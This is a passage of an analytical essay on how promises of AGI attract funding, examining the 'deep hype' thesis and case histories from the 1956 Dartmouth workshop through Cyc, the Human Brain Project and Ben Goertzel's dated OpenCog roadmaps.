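Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is easier to sell to investors because it is unclear what they would be buying, and calls the result "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype, which rises around a product and falls when the product disappoints, deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise never clearly fails.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain hype about AGI. Four concern what the term means, what people would use AGI for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The argument builds on the sociologist Jens Beckert's idea of "fictional expectations", imagined futures on which people act as if they were real. Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, reports Beckert's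 view that such expectations give people a common focus and affect who receives resources.

The mechanism is clearest in predictions about timing. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is about eight years if it means three thousand days and nearly fourteen if it means five thousand. A month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Both predictions may make an investor feel an urgent need to act, but no particular year would prove either of them wrong.

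The evidence for the rest is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles, but supports this with single statements by different people. Showing it would require following one person's dates through several rounds of fundraising. Some of the examples are also quite precise. In 2011 Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. Belsunces Gonçalves treats that figure as a sign of financial speculation, but an accountant could check it, which suggests that the investor with the most at stake did not want the term left vague.

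Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote in 2025 that AGI remained almost entirely speculative, and that deep hype often brings no tangible progress. OpenAI's later results in mathematics make the claim about progress look wrong for at least one large laboratory. Vagueness may still have helped fund that progress. The theory would gain support if funding fell whenever a project committed to a definition, or if leaders avoided definitions even after a success, as Greg Brockman did in September 2026.

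### What a close reading can't settle

Both papers analyse what AI leaders have said and written, which can show how a vision might affect its readers but not how it did. Barkett acknowledges this, calling the essays attempts to establish a shared vision and leaving open whether they succeeded. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing which statements to analyse, so a reader can't tell whether a different selection would have led to a different conclusion. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, sees a related problem in the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. Scholars can write as though a vision spread because it was communal, when they call it communal only because it has spread. Showing that it has spread takes evidence, such as investors' memos or interviews with recruits about why they joined.

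A self-serving prediction can be true. Gordon Moore had a financial interest in chips that kept improving, and Moore's law held anyway. A forecaster's financial interest is a good reason to check their prediction and give their unsupported claims less weight, but the prediction still has to be judged against what happens. Anyone can score company leaders' forecasts the same way as other people's. Barkett agrees that the analysis doesn't show Altman or Amodei to be wrong about AGI.

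### Missing ideas, secret plans and honest warnings

The simplest explanation is that these projects have no technical plan to publish. Armstrong and Sotala thought AGI might still need ideas that nobody has had, and if so, nobody could honestly write a plan for building it. This explanation would be more likely if researchers inside the same project disagreed about what was missing, if plans appeared soon after new ideas did, and if people with visions in better-understood fields published plans alongside them. The last of these has some support. According to *A Brief History of a Short Hype*, the historian Patrick McCray gave the name "visioneers" to people who promised technological futures and also did detailed engineering studies to bring them about. But a lack of ideas doesn't explain why a project would publish a vision, since it could publish only its experiments, just as a laboratory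 that doesn't know how to cure a disease can.

A project may also have a plan and keep it secret. If OpenAI does know how to build AGI, as Altman has said, it has obvious reasons not to share the method. Outsiders can't at first tell a secret plan from no plan, but the difference should become visible over time. A company that is following a plan should order the equipment it needs well in advance and get results in roughly the order it predicted internally. Staff who leave for rivals should take some of the method with them. A company without a plan would change direction more often and be surprised by its own successes.

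The two reasons for secrecy also lead to different behaviour. A patent can stop a competitor from selling a design, but it makes the design public, including to people who would misuse it. A project worried mainly about competitors might therefore use patents, while one worried about safety would avoid them and perhaps brief a government in private. Until some of this evidence appears, outsiders should give little weight to a claim to have a secret plan, because such a claim is easy to make and attracts money in the same way as any other promise.

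Or the authors may believe what they write. If AGI is coming soon, governments and the public need warning, and they can prepare for its effects on jobs or security without a technical plan for building it. Amodei's essay gives some support to this reading. He explains that Anthropic had mostly kept quiet about the benefits of AI because it could have more influence by focusing on the risks, and because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists.

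Belsunces Gonçalves is also suspicious of warnings, because they tell investors that the product is powerful and present the company as its responsible guardian. Altman has also backed Worldcoin, a business that sells identity and financial services for a world transformed by AI, so he stands to gain from the problems AI creates as well as from the technology. But if promises and warnings both count as salesmanship, no public statement by a company could count as sincere, and the suspicion can't be tested against them.

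Actions that go against a company's own interests are a better test of sincerity. A company that believes its warnings should sometimes delay a profitable product, or support rules that would bind it as well as its competitors. Its leaders should also say much the same things in private as in public, so records such as the emails among OpenAI's founders, released in a lawsuit, are more useful here than published essays. Sincerity would not rule out the loop, though, because a promise can attract money whether or not its author believes it, and recruits are probably quicker to follow someone who does.

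## Case histories: earlier programmes that won funding with a dated promise

The best-documented programmes only partly fit the idea that a promise of thinking machines helps to bring itself about. In that account, researchers make the promise, a funder pays because of it, and the money then produces some of what they described. But the largest early sums came through an official who expected thinking machines to take a long time, and the sharpest early cut had little to do with a missed date.

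### One summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study thinking machines for two months the next summer. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues' *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gave the field its name. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves, if a well-chosen group worked together for one summer.

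The plan was mostly a list of questions under seven headings. Under the one about language, the organisers admitted that nobody had stated their idea precisely or worked out an example. Each organiser added a statement of personal plans. Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, hoped to arrive with a model of a learning machine that was nearly ready to program. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM saw two ways to give a machine originality and could not tell "how many years or generations" they would take. The budget was far more definite: six salaries of $1,200, two of $700, $500 for a secretary and so on, to a total of $13,500. (The items actually add up to $13,000.)

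The foundation, the first funder of AI under that name, gave $7,500, a little over half of what was requested. Robert Morison, the official who handled the request, doubted the promise. He told McCarthy that the new field was "difficult to grasp very clearly" and deserved "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the summer from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. About twenty people came, most of them briefly. Three stayed for all eight weeks, and three to eight were there on a typical day. On 7 August McCarthy asked whether the group would work on chess together. Minsky was firmly against it, others were lukewarm, and they never found a joint project. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy blamed the small grant and, above all, the participants' attachment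 to their own research. He had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI and did not get one.

The best work shown at Dartmouth was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic. The Air Force had already paid for it, and its makers brought it for a few days. The summer's own effects took longer to appear. A chance remark by McCarthy helped Ray Solomonoff develop a mathematical theory of prediction, which later became part of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run. Moor (2006) concludes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that a shared vision launched the field, since the participants agreed on neither a method nor a theory.

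Rockefeller's spending on computing peaked with that grant. Much more money came from the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which opened a computing office in 1962. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one programme at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Its yearly spending on AI was roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

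J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office, doubted early dates for AI. In 1960 he had written that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little serious military thinking on their own before 1980. He guessed that people and computers would work as partners for 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He backed AI because he thought military command systems would need it. The researchers at MIT, at least, got their money without committing to a year.

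### Predictions for 1967 and after

Simon made his dated predictions in a banquet talk to operations researchers in November 1957, not in a grant application. In the lecture, printed as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include his warning that examples of successful programs were "still very few".

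Only the first of these predictions can be judged without dispute, and it came true in 1997, thirty years late. Mathematicians could disagree about which computer proof first fulfilled the second, but OpenAI's recent results leave no doubt that it has been fulfilled. The third was so loose that Simon could almost have claimed it on the night of the speech, because "a competent judge" had already told him that music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois was interesting. The fourth was also loose, since a theory could qualify merely by being a qualitative statement about programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech. Simon also predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems that people do, but he gave no year, saying only that it would happen in "a visible future".

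In 1960 Simon did give a date, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, thinks commentators exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face service. That defence doesn't quite work, because people have a comparative advantage wherever their disadvantage is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was plain, and it had not come true by 1980.

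Muehlhauser is more convincing about Minsky. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But the most startling quotation, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon. The quotation is too unreliable to count as a failed prediction.

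McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford came closest to winning government money with a dated promise. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and ARPA increased Stanford's allocation in 1965. Moravec's account is second-hand and was written 25 years later, so it can't show that the date brought in the money. No such machine existed when the decade ended. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years.

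Funders could have found a second opinion in the sharp critique of AI that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 for RAND, the think tank that the Air Force had set up. AI researchers hardly responded to it. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be poor but found it largely correct for roughly the right reasons, though he admitted that it is easy to be impressed with fifty years of hindsight.

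### Britain stops paying

The best-known predictions were American, but Britain made the sharpest cut in AI funding. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding on requests for AI money. Its head asked James Lighthill, an eminent specialist in fluid dynamics who was new to AI, to survey the field. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged his inexperience and described the survey as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

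Lighthill found that automation had brought gains in factories and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists, but he was far more dismissive of AI research for its own sake. The government then ended support for AI at all but two universities, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes.

The council seems to have acted for its own reasons rather than to punish broken promises. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on work by the historian Jon Agar, the council was worried about costs and gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what it expected the report to find. How far this influenced him is uncertain. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses the affair to study how scientists think research relates to practical applications, a separate issue from any dispute about dates.

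As a group, British researchers had not promised much by any particular year. Donald Michie, who wrote one of the replies the council printed with Lighthill's survey, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and the 42% who said more than 50 turned out to be right.

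In the United States, AI funding also came under pressure for reasons other than the forecasts. In 1966 a government committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for that work. In 1969 Congress required the military to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA's spending on AI fell in the early 1970s. Even so, the AI historian Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

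### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Engineers knew roughly how to start building the machines, which would run logic programs on many processors at once, with a target speed measured in logical inferences per second. The plan also included a vision of computers that would converse, translate and reason from large stores of knowledge, but nobody had a comparable design for that.

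The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion, or some $400 million, between 1982 and 1992. The engineers built working parallel machines and a programming language for them, but not a computer that could hold a conversation. Meanwhile, cheap general-purpose chips improved so fast that few companies wanted special hardware for logic, and in 1992 the trade ministry gave the software away. A much smaller follow-up project ran for a couple of years.

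The announcement had already prompted heavy spending in other countries. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to keep up with Japan. DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 (Roland and Shiman, 2002, *Strategic Computing*), and spent roughly $1 billion on it. In Britain, the Alvey programme restored the AI funding that had been cut after the Lighthill report. The British government revived AI research in response to Japan's promise, years before anyone could know whether Japan would keep it.

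This is the clearest case of the effect that sociologists of expectations describe, in which people feel obliged to act on a promise they didn't make. It is a weaker precedent for AGI. Muehlhauser argues that most of the excitement of the early 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules to one narrow job. Some of these worked. One that configured computer orders was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three published dates for human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from computer power.

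Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is rare evidence of motive, and he had no reason to invent it. Two years later, while funding was still plentiful, a panel of senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what inflated expectations might bring.

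### Cyc and the size of common sense

In 1984, at MCC, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a very long-term project to write down common sense by hand as statements in formal logic. People know thousands of everyday facts, for example that water falls out of a glass turned upside down, and programs of the time had none of them. Lenat hoped that a machine given enough of these facts could read and learn the rest for itself.

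Lenat's plan was very specific compared with others in this history. The work consisted of typing in rules, which anyone could start doing. In 1986 he estimated that it would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, or about twelve years for a team of thirty.

By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and other assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. This count isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because many of the later entries are simple facts, but the labour is directly comparable, and it was already about three times the estimate. Cyc had still not reached the point where it would take over its own education. Lenat probably made the kind of error that staged planning encourages, because the list of what common sense contains kept getting longer as people worked through it.

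Cyc remained funded after it missed its estimate. In the mid-1990s the project left MCC and became a company, Cycorp, which was funded by government contracts and by customers who wanted to use the knowledge base for smaller purposes. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. A project can survive a missed estimate when somebody will pay for the partial result, which gives Cyc an advantage over any design that is useless until it is finished.

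### A human brain in ten years

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain in a computer was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He already led Blue Brain, a project to simulate rat brain tissue in detail. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two scientific flagships, each with a headline budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Work began that autumn, so the project's ten years were due to end in 2023, four years after the date Markram had given in Oxford.

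The plan was to measure as many types of neuron as possible, infer how they connect and assemble the whole in software. It was detailed enough for other neuroscientists to criticise. In July 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter protesting that the project's aims were too narrow and its management was poor. Many also thought that too little was known about the brain for a simulation of it to mean much. A mediator upheld much of the criticism in 2015, and the project dissolved the small executive group that included Markram.

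In 2015 Blue Brain published its simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project closed in 2023, having spent about €600 million. The project left detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform that researchers still use, but no simulated human brain.

Armstrong and Sotala had singled out brain simulation as a route to AGI that might need only sustained work and no new insight. The European project is a poor test of that idea, because it never tried to scan one whole human brain and copy it. It does show that a sponsor's other reasons for funding a project can matter more than a promised date. The Commission wanted a large European project in computing and brain research, and it kept funding one after dropping the man who made the promise.

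### The cases that historians remember

Documents like Morison's letter and admissions like Winston's can show what came first and sometimes why a particular person paid or exaggerated, but not how common such behaviour was. People remember Simon's chess prediction because it was wrong and Simon was famous. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI publications don't discuss the speed of progress, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

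The written forecasts that survive are a skewed sample too. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser sorted, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for forecasts moved in some of the same circles, which made these ones easier to find. Scoring larger collections reduces the bias towards famous forecasts more than it reduces this skew.

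Choosing only programmes that won money also biases the sample. A group that promised a thinking machine by 1970 and got no funding has left historians few records, so a list of funded promises makes promising look more effective than it was. A fairer test would compare the applications one funder accepted in a single year with those it refused, to see whether applications with dates were accepted more often.

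## The AGI community's own roadmaps and what became of them

The researchers who took up the name AGI in the 2000s mostly failed to raise the money they wanted, but they left unusually good records. Ben Goertzel worked on two of their roadmaps. The one from 2011 gives dates for everything up to self-improving machines in 2021–23, and all of those dates have passed. The one published in 2012 has milestones but no dates.

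### A map without dates

The 2012 roadmap came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Its contributors, Adams and eleven colleagues, took their goal from Nils Nilsson, who thought human-level AI would mean machines that could do most of the work people do for pay. He wanted researchers to build one system with modest built-in abilities and then teach it, instead of writing a separate program for each job.

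The contributors thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. Nearly every project with a robot or a virtual character had made its own framework, and other teams usually couldn't repeat the experiments. So the contributors drew a map that could place any project along two axes from child psychology. One axis follows Jean Piaget, who held that children first learn to perceive and handle things, then to represent them in words and pictures, then to reason about classes and numbers, and from adolescence to reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people, such as tools like books and calculators, and help with tasks just beyond their ability. Full human-level intelligence is at the far end of both axes.

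They then placed seven test scenarios on the map. (The paper has headings for only six, so the robot and virtual versions of preschool presumably count separately.)

- A system learns to play video games that its makers have never seen. It gets the picture, the sound, a controller and the score.
- In preschool, a robot or a virtual character plays with blocks and balls and talks with a teacher, who can adapt the tests that psychologists use on small children.
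- For reading, the system works through the primary-school curriculum from picture books upwards, and eventually has to judge whether an author is fair.
- Given a film, it retells the story in words, or it turns a written story into a film sequence.
- At high school it joins a real class as a character on a big screen. Hidden staff may do its seeing and hearing for it, and surveys of its classmates count towards its assessment.
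- The last is Wozniak's coffee test, in a version where the robot also has to knock, explain itself and make the coffee to the householder's taste.

Each scenario would need a set of tasks covering 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. In one sample task, Ben moves a ball from a red box to a blue one while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to work out where Sam thinks the ball is.

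The group's reason for stopping there had more to do with cooperation than with forecasting. Researchers in robotics and neural networks often expected perception and movement to come first and language and reasoning later, while researchers who worked with logic tended to expect the reverse. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, so the group declined to choose one. It doubted that a contest could cover the whole roadmap for much the same reason, since the rules would have to put some tasks ahead of others. It also left the numerical measures for later and invited others to help write them. Without an agreed order or measure, the group had nothing to attach a date to.

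That decision has held up well. In January 2026 Goertzel observed in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that AI systems had mastered the International Mathematical Olympiad while AI assistants still forgot last week's conversation. Children develop these abilities in the opposite order, so if the group had put dates on Piaget's stages, it would probably have got the sequence wrong as well as the years. Some of the scenarios have aged better than the stages. The video-game test, for example, is close to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra did well.

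GoodAI, a company that set out to build human-level AGI, also wanted to make comparison possible. Its *AI Roadmap Institute* exists to map, study and compare other groups' roadmaps, which it sorts into those about how to build general AI and those about keeping people safe during and after its arrival. The institute's statement of purpose mentions "genuine measurement of progress" but proposes no unit, the same problem on which Adams and colleagues had got stuck.

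### Twelve years to human-level AGI

OpenCog is open-source software that Goertzel and others launched in 2008, using code that his company Novamente had been developing since 2001. Its central component, the Atomspace, is a shared store that holds knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Several learning programs read from it and write to it. One reasons about uncertain facts, another evolves small programs to fit data, and a third handles vision. Goertzel's design relies on these programs helping one another, which he calls cognitive synergy.

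In 2011 OpenCog set out a schedule "all the way from here to advanced human-level AGI".

| Years | Stage | Main promises | Could an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | "Toddler-level" agent | A game character that learns and holds simple conversations in English; version 1.0 | The release, yes; "toddler-level", no |
| 2013–14 | Complete proto-AGI mind | Robot control, language learning from experience, a massive knowledge store; version 2.0 | Partly |
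| 2015–16 | Advanced learning and reasoning | Robots outside the laboratory; first experiments in proving theorems | Barely, since an attempt at theorem-proving would count |
| 2017–18 | "AGI experts" | A scientist that runs a small biology laboratory alone; a household robot; a virtual assistant | Yes |
| 2019–21 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | The earlier agents combined in one mind, which learns programming | No |
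| 2021–23 | Advanced self-improvement | More changes to its own code, with trial runs in constrained environments | Partly |

The artificial scientist has the clearest criteria. It was to design its own experiments, operate the equipment, analyse the results and describe them in English, all of which a visitor to the laboratory could have checked. The criteria for human-level AGI are the vaguest. The schedule includes no test for it, and a team could have combined its agents and taught the resulting system some programming without coming near human level. The schedule's only numerical target is for OpenCog to be part of advanced AI courses in at least six universities, which the developers undertook only to "seek".

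The developers were more candid about their schedule than most who publish dates for AGI. They warned that some tasks would run early or late because their funding came from several sources with their own goals, and that they had put off parts of the 2013–14 work for lack of staff. They also wrote that if the design was badly wrong or incomplete, the timeline might need substantial revision and extension, but they didn't describe any result that would show the design to be wrong.

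A separate plan for the first two years was much more exact. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a wiki page last edited in March 2011, sets an internal milestone for 15 July, when a character would learn from a human player in a world of blocks and the team would make a five-to-ten-minute video. A public test version was due on 1 October 2011. By March 2012 the character would play hide-and-seek, which requires some grasp of what the other player knows. Version 1.0 was due on 31 December 2012.

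The last of these releases included the kind of small experiment that could have tested cognitive synergy early. The developers planned to connect the reasoning program with the one that evolves programs, so that each could learn from the other's results. But they set no target for the pair, so even a successful connection would not have been evidence for or against the theory.

### What existed when the dates came

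In February 2013, two months after the toddler-level agent was due, Goertzel was seeking money with *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture*. That alone doesn't show that the first stage had failed, because robots are harder than game characters. His fuller request that December, *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), described various research prototypes that controlled virtual characters, and "partial implementations of many of the algorithms" in the design. Parts of OpenCog had also proved useful for ordinary data mining, for example in genomics. But the complete proto-AGI mind due by the end of 2014 was still mostly a design. In a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu conceded that such architectures in general "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested".

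*Project PrimeAGI*, a pitch to donors from about 2016, asked for $6 million over three years to build a robot head that could hold a simple conversation, understand who and where it was, and learn roughly as a young child does. That is close to the stage due in 2012, so the work had advanced little. The search for donors seems to have failed, since Goertzel still named lack of money as a main obstacle four years later.

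The artificial scientist was due by the end of 2018. The following month Matt Mahoney, a contributor to the AGI mailing list, summed up the project's first decade. The vision program could recognise handwritten digits, but neither it nor the program-evolving component had ever run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The language component broke easily and had no good way to learn from ordinary text. The shared store, which was meant to connect all the components, scaled badly. Linas Vepstas, one of the original developers, had just published a review comparing AGI research to astronomy, where amateurs can enjoy binoculars but important discoveries take expensive equipment. Vepstas (2019) answered Mahoney's post with "We're on the same wavelength, it seems," though he may not have agreed with every detail. Goertzel did not. He has objected that such lists leave out the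 reasoning program, which he thinks the most critical part, and that the store worked better in biomedical research than in language.

By 2020, midway through the period planned for human-level AGI, Goertzel's team was building Hyperon, a replacement for OpenCog. There was no human-level system to begin the self-improvement planned for 2021–23. In January 2026 Goertzel wrote that "we're not there yet" on human-level machines.

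The 2011 schedule left at least six years between a toddler-level agent and human-level AGI. In December 2013 Goertzel put the first phase, now defined as a system with the general intelligence of a three-to-five-year-old child, at the end of 2018 and a human-level machine three years later. The early milestone had slipped by about six years, but the end date was still 2021. He argued that the first phase would solve the hardest problems and that the remaining step was smaller. That could be true, but nothing that had happened since 2011 supported it.

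### "Ten years if we really tried"

Goertzel had been giving dates for some time before the OpenCog schedule, and went on afterwards. Most of them carried a condition.

| Given in | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016, for a "positive Singularity" | If people really tried |
| 2007 | 2020, or about 2012 with Novamente's own system | A concerted funding effort; for 2012, everything also going right |
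| 2009 | 2016 | As in 2006 |
| 2011 | 2019–21 | A roughly correct design |
| 2013 | 2021 | $80 million and 80 staff |
| About 2016 | 2025–30 | $6 million for the first of three phases |
| 2020 | 2025–27 | "Reasonable funding" |

Goertzel acknowledged that some of these were loose. In a talk published in 2007, he said that what will happen is much easier to predict than when, and offered 2020 as a number "not quite out of a hat", partly because it had a nice ring to it. Novamente's software was then perhaps 40% complete, and three people had just begun working on it full time.

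The 2009 date has a flaw that is easy to miss. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) watched Goertzel tell the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that he had called a talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006 and now had just seven years left. The original ten years applied only if people really tried. By Goertzel's own account in 2007, nobody was yet funding a concerted effort. So the countdown shouldn't have started, and he still had ten years to go. (It may have been a joke. He closed by asking the audience for money and C++ programmers.)

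In 2020 he gave a general range of five to twenty years for AGI, and said his own team could fairly likely build it in five to seven if it got the funding. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* reports that in the same interview he blamed computing infrastructure badly suited to AGI and a lack of funding. He thought deep neural networks would reach their limits fairly soon, and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were spending their resources on "intellectual dead ends". His current date of 2029 is within the general range but two years past the end of the range for his own team.

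### Was it the money?

Goertzel has said that a lack of resources would have been enough to make OpenCog miss its dates, whatever else was wrong with the design. He has a good case. In 2013 he thought the job needed $80 million over eight years, or less than a third of that with staff in cheaper countries. He told the Vashon-Maury Island Beachcomber for *After Epstein* (2026) that all his AI projects together, of which OpenCog was only one, had drawn "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million" over about 17 years.

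Hong Kong's government was one of OpenCog's steadier funders. Three projects at Hong Kong Polytechnic University received HK$8.9 million between 2010 and 2016, according to The Indian Express' *Jeffrey Epstein gave funds to AI researcher Ben Goertzel* (2026). That is about US$1.1 million, less than two months of the spending Goertzel proposed in 2013. (The 2013 proposals went to a foundation of Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, whose files the US Justice Department later released. There is no evidence linking Goertzel to his crimes.)

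The condition was never met, because nobody ran the full design at the scale its inventor thought necessary. The absence of AGI in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about whether the design would have worked.

The shortage of money is a weaker excuse for the early stages. In the two-year plan, the developers stated that they should be able to reach most of the 2011–12 milestones with the funding they already had. The exceptions were mainly in vision and language. In the longer schedule, they wrote that extra money might bring the dates forward, but they hadn't worked out by how much. Goertzel has since said that nobody ever proposed those milestones as achievable regardless of resources, though a reader in 2011 could easily have thought otherwise.

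Funding would also have had to cover research on unsolved problems. The 2013 proposal describes a "full design" but acknowledges that many medium- and lower-level problems in the algorithms remain open. Goertzel has also conceded that weaknesses in the old software would have kept it from human-level AGI without many awkward workarounds, though he thinks a better-funded project would have rebuilt it sooner. The 2011–12 plan marked a version of the shared store that could run across many machines as optional, but it became one of the main problems.

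Money for AGI was not always scarce, either. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel recalls approaching "literally hundreds of sources" when few people took the subject seriously, which is probably a fair description of the years before about 2014. But by 2016 investors had begun to fund AGI, and that year's pitch listed $500 million for DeepMind, $40 million for Vicarious, $10 million for GoodAI and $1 billion committed to OpenAI. Wealthy people were mostly choosing other teams, though they may have chosen badly. The pitch also claimed that paying ten developers might indirectly bring in a thousand more, although the project had about 50 participants after eight years as open-source software.

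This history fits poorly with the theory that bold promises attract the money needed to fulfil them. Goertzel had a vision, a target date, a long technical design and some fame, and he kept at it for two decades, but the large sums went elsewhere.

They went mostly to the approach he had written off. Large neural networks did not stall soon after 2020, and in November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Goertzel deserves some credit, because in January he had predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved problems in 2026, possibly including the Clay Millennium problems, of which the Riemann hypothesis is one. He did much better at forecasting other people's systems a year ahead than his own ten years ahead, though these are very different tasks.

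Goertzel's defenders can say that his rivals had more money, and that OpenCog might have done as well with a billion dollars. But Goertzel has resisted the idea that scale is what matters. When Mahoney stressed the need for huge amounts of hardware, Goertzel (2019) replied that Mahoney was underplaying the speedup possible from better algorithms. If so, a small team with the right algorithms should have had more to show. Goertzel can also argue, as he believes, that today's models are still not AGI, and that the missing pieces will turn out to be memory and explicit reasoning of the sort he has worked on. That may yet prove right, and it would support some of his theory, but his predicted dates would still have been wrong.

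### The plans still running

The project now has two branches. The older OpenCog code is still available, with Vepstas as the contact for users and investors, and its learning work mostly concerns language. Goertzel has moved to Hyperon. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, he estimated that Hyperon needed another 18 to 24 months to become an advanced test version that researchers could use for AGI work, and that human-level AGI would follow in some small number of years, depending on resources. He still leads Hyperon, along with newer software named OmegaClaw, and neither has produced a human-level system.

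Peter Voss, who shares credit for the name AGI in some accounts, has the most specific current plan from the older community. His *The Secret is Out* describes a system that runs on a single ordinary computer and learns as a child does, starting with concrete examples, until it can study on its own. About half of his 12 staff write its lessons and tests. The finished system should be able to learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no extra help or time.

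Paying customers drew Voss's company away from AGI, a problem Goertzel also complained of. Around 2019 it had a promising AGI prototype, but it then turned to call centres and added hand-written rules to make the product reliable. That business has earned more than $100 million in revenue. In late 2024 the company returned to AGI and removed the rules. By Voss's account, the system has reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work, and is progressing towards the level of a five-year-old. He wants about 50 more people and expects the system to reach adult level within 18 to 24 months of getting them. He thinks only engineering problems remain.

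That comes to between 90 and 125 person-years to get from a small child to an educated adult, roughly ten times what the first stage took. The estimate depends on a guess about how fast the difficulty grows, and Cyc's builders, who also thought that only labour remained, guessed far too low. Voss has an advantage over OpenCog because his milestones are tied to ages, and psychologists have standard tests for children of those ages. He says that his team uses such tests along with its own, but he gives no scores. Having outsiders give the tests and publishing the results would cost far less than 50 salaries, and would give a funder some evidence before paying for the rest.

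## What private records show about money and recruits

OpenAI announced a billion dollars in funding on the day it launched in December 2015, though it had less of a design for AGI than Goertzel, who had failed for years to find donors. The founders' emails to one another, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, show what they wanted the announcement to achieve and what they thought of their chances.

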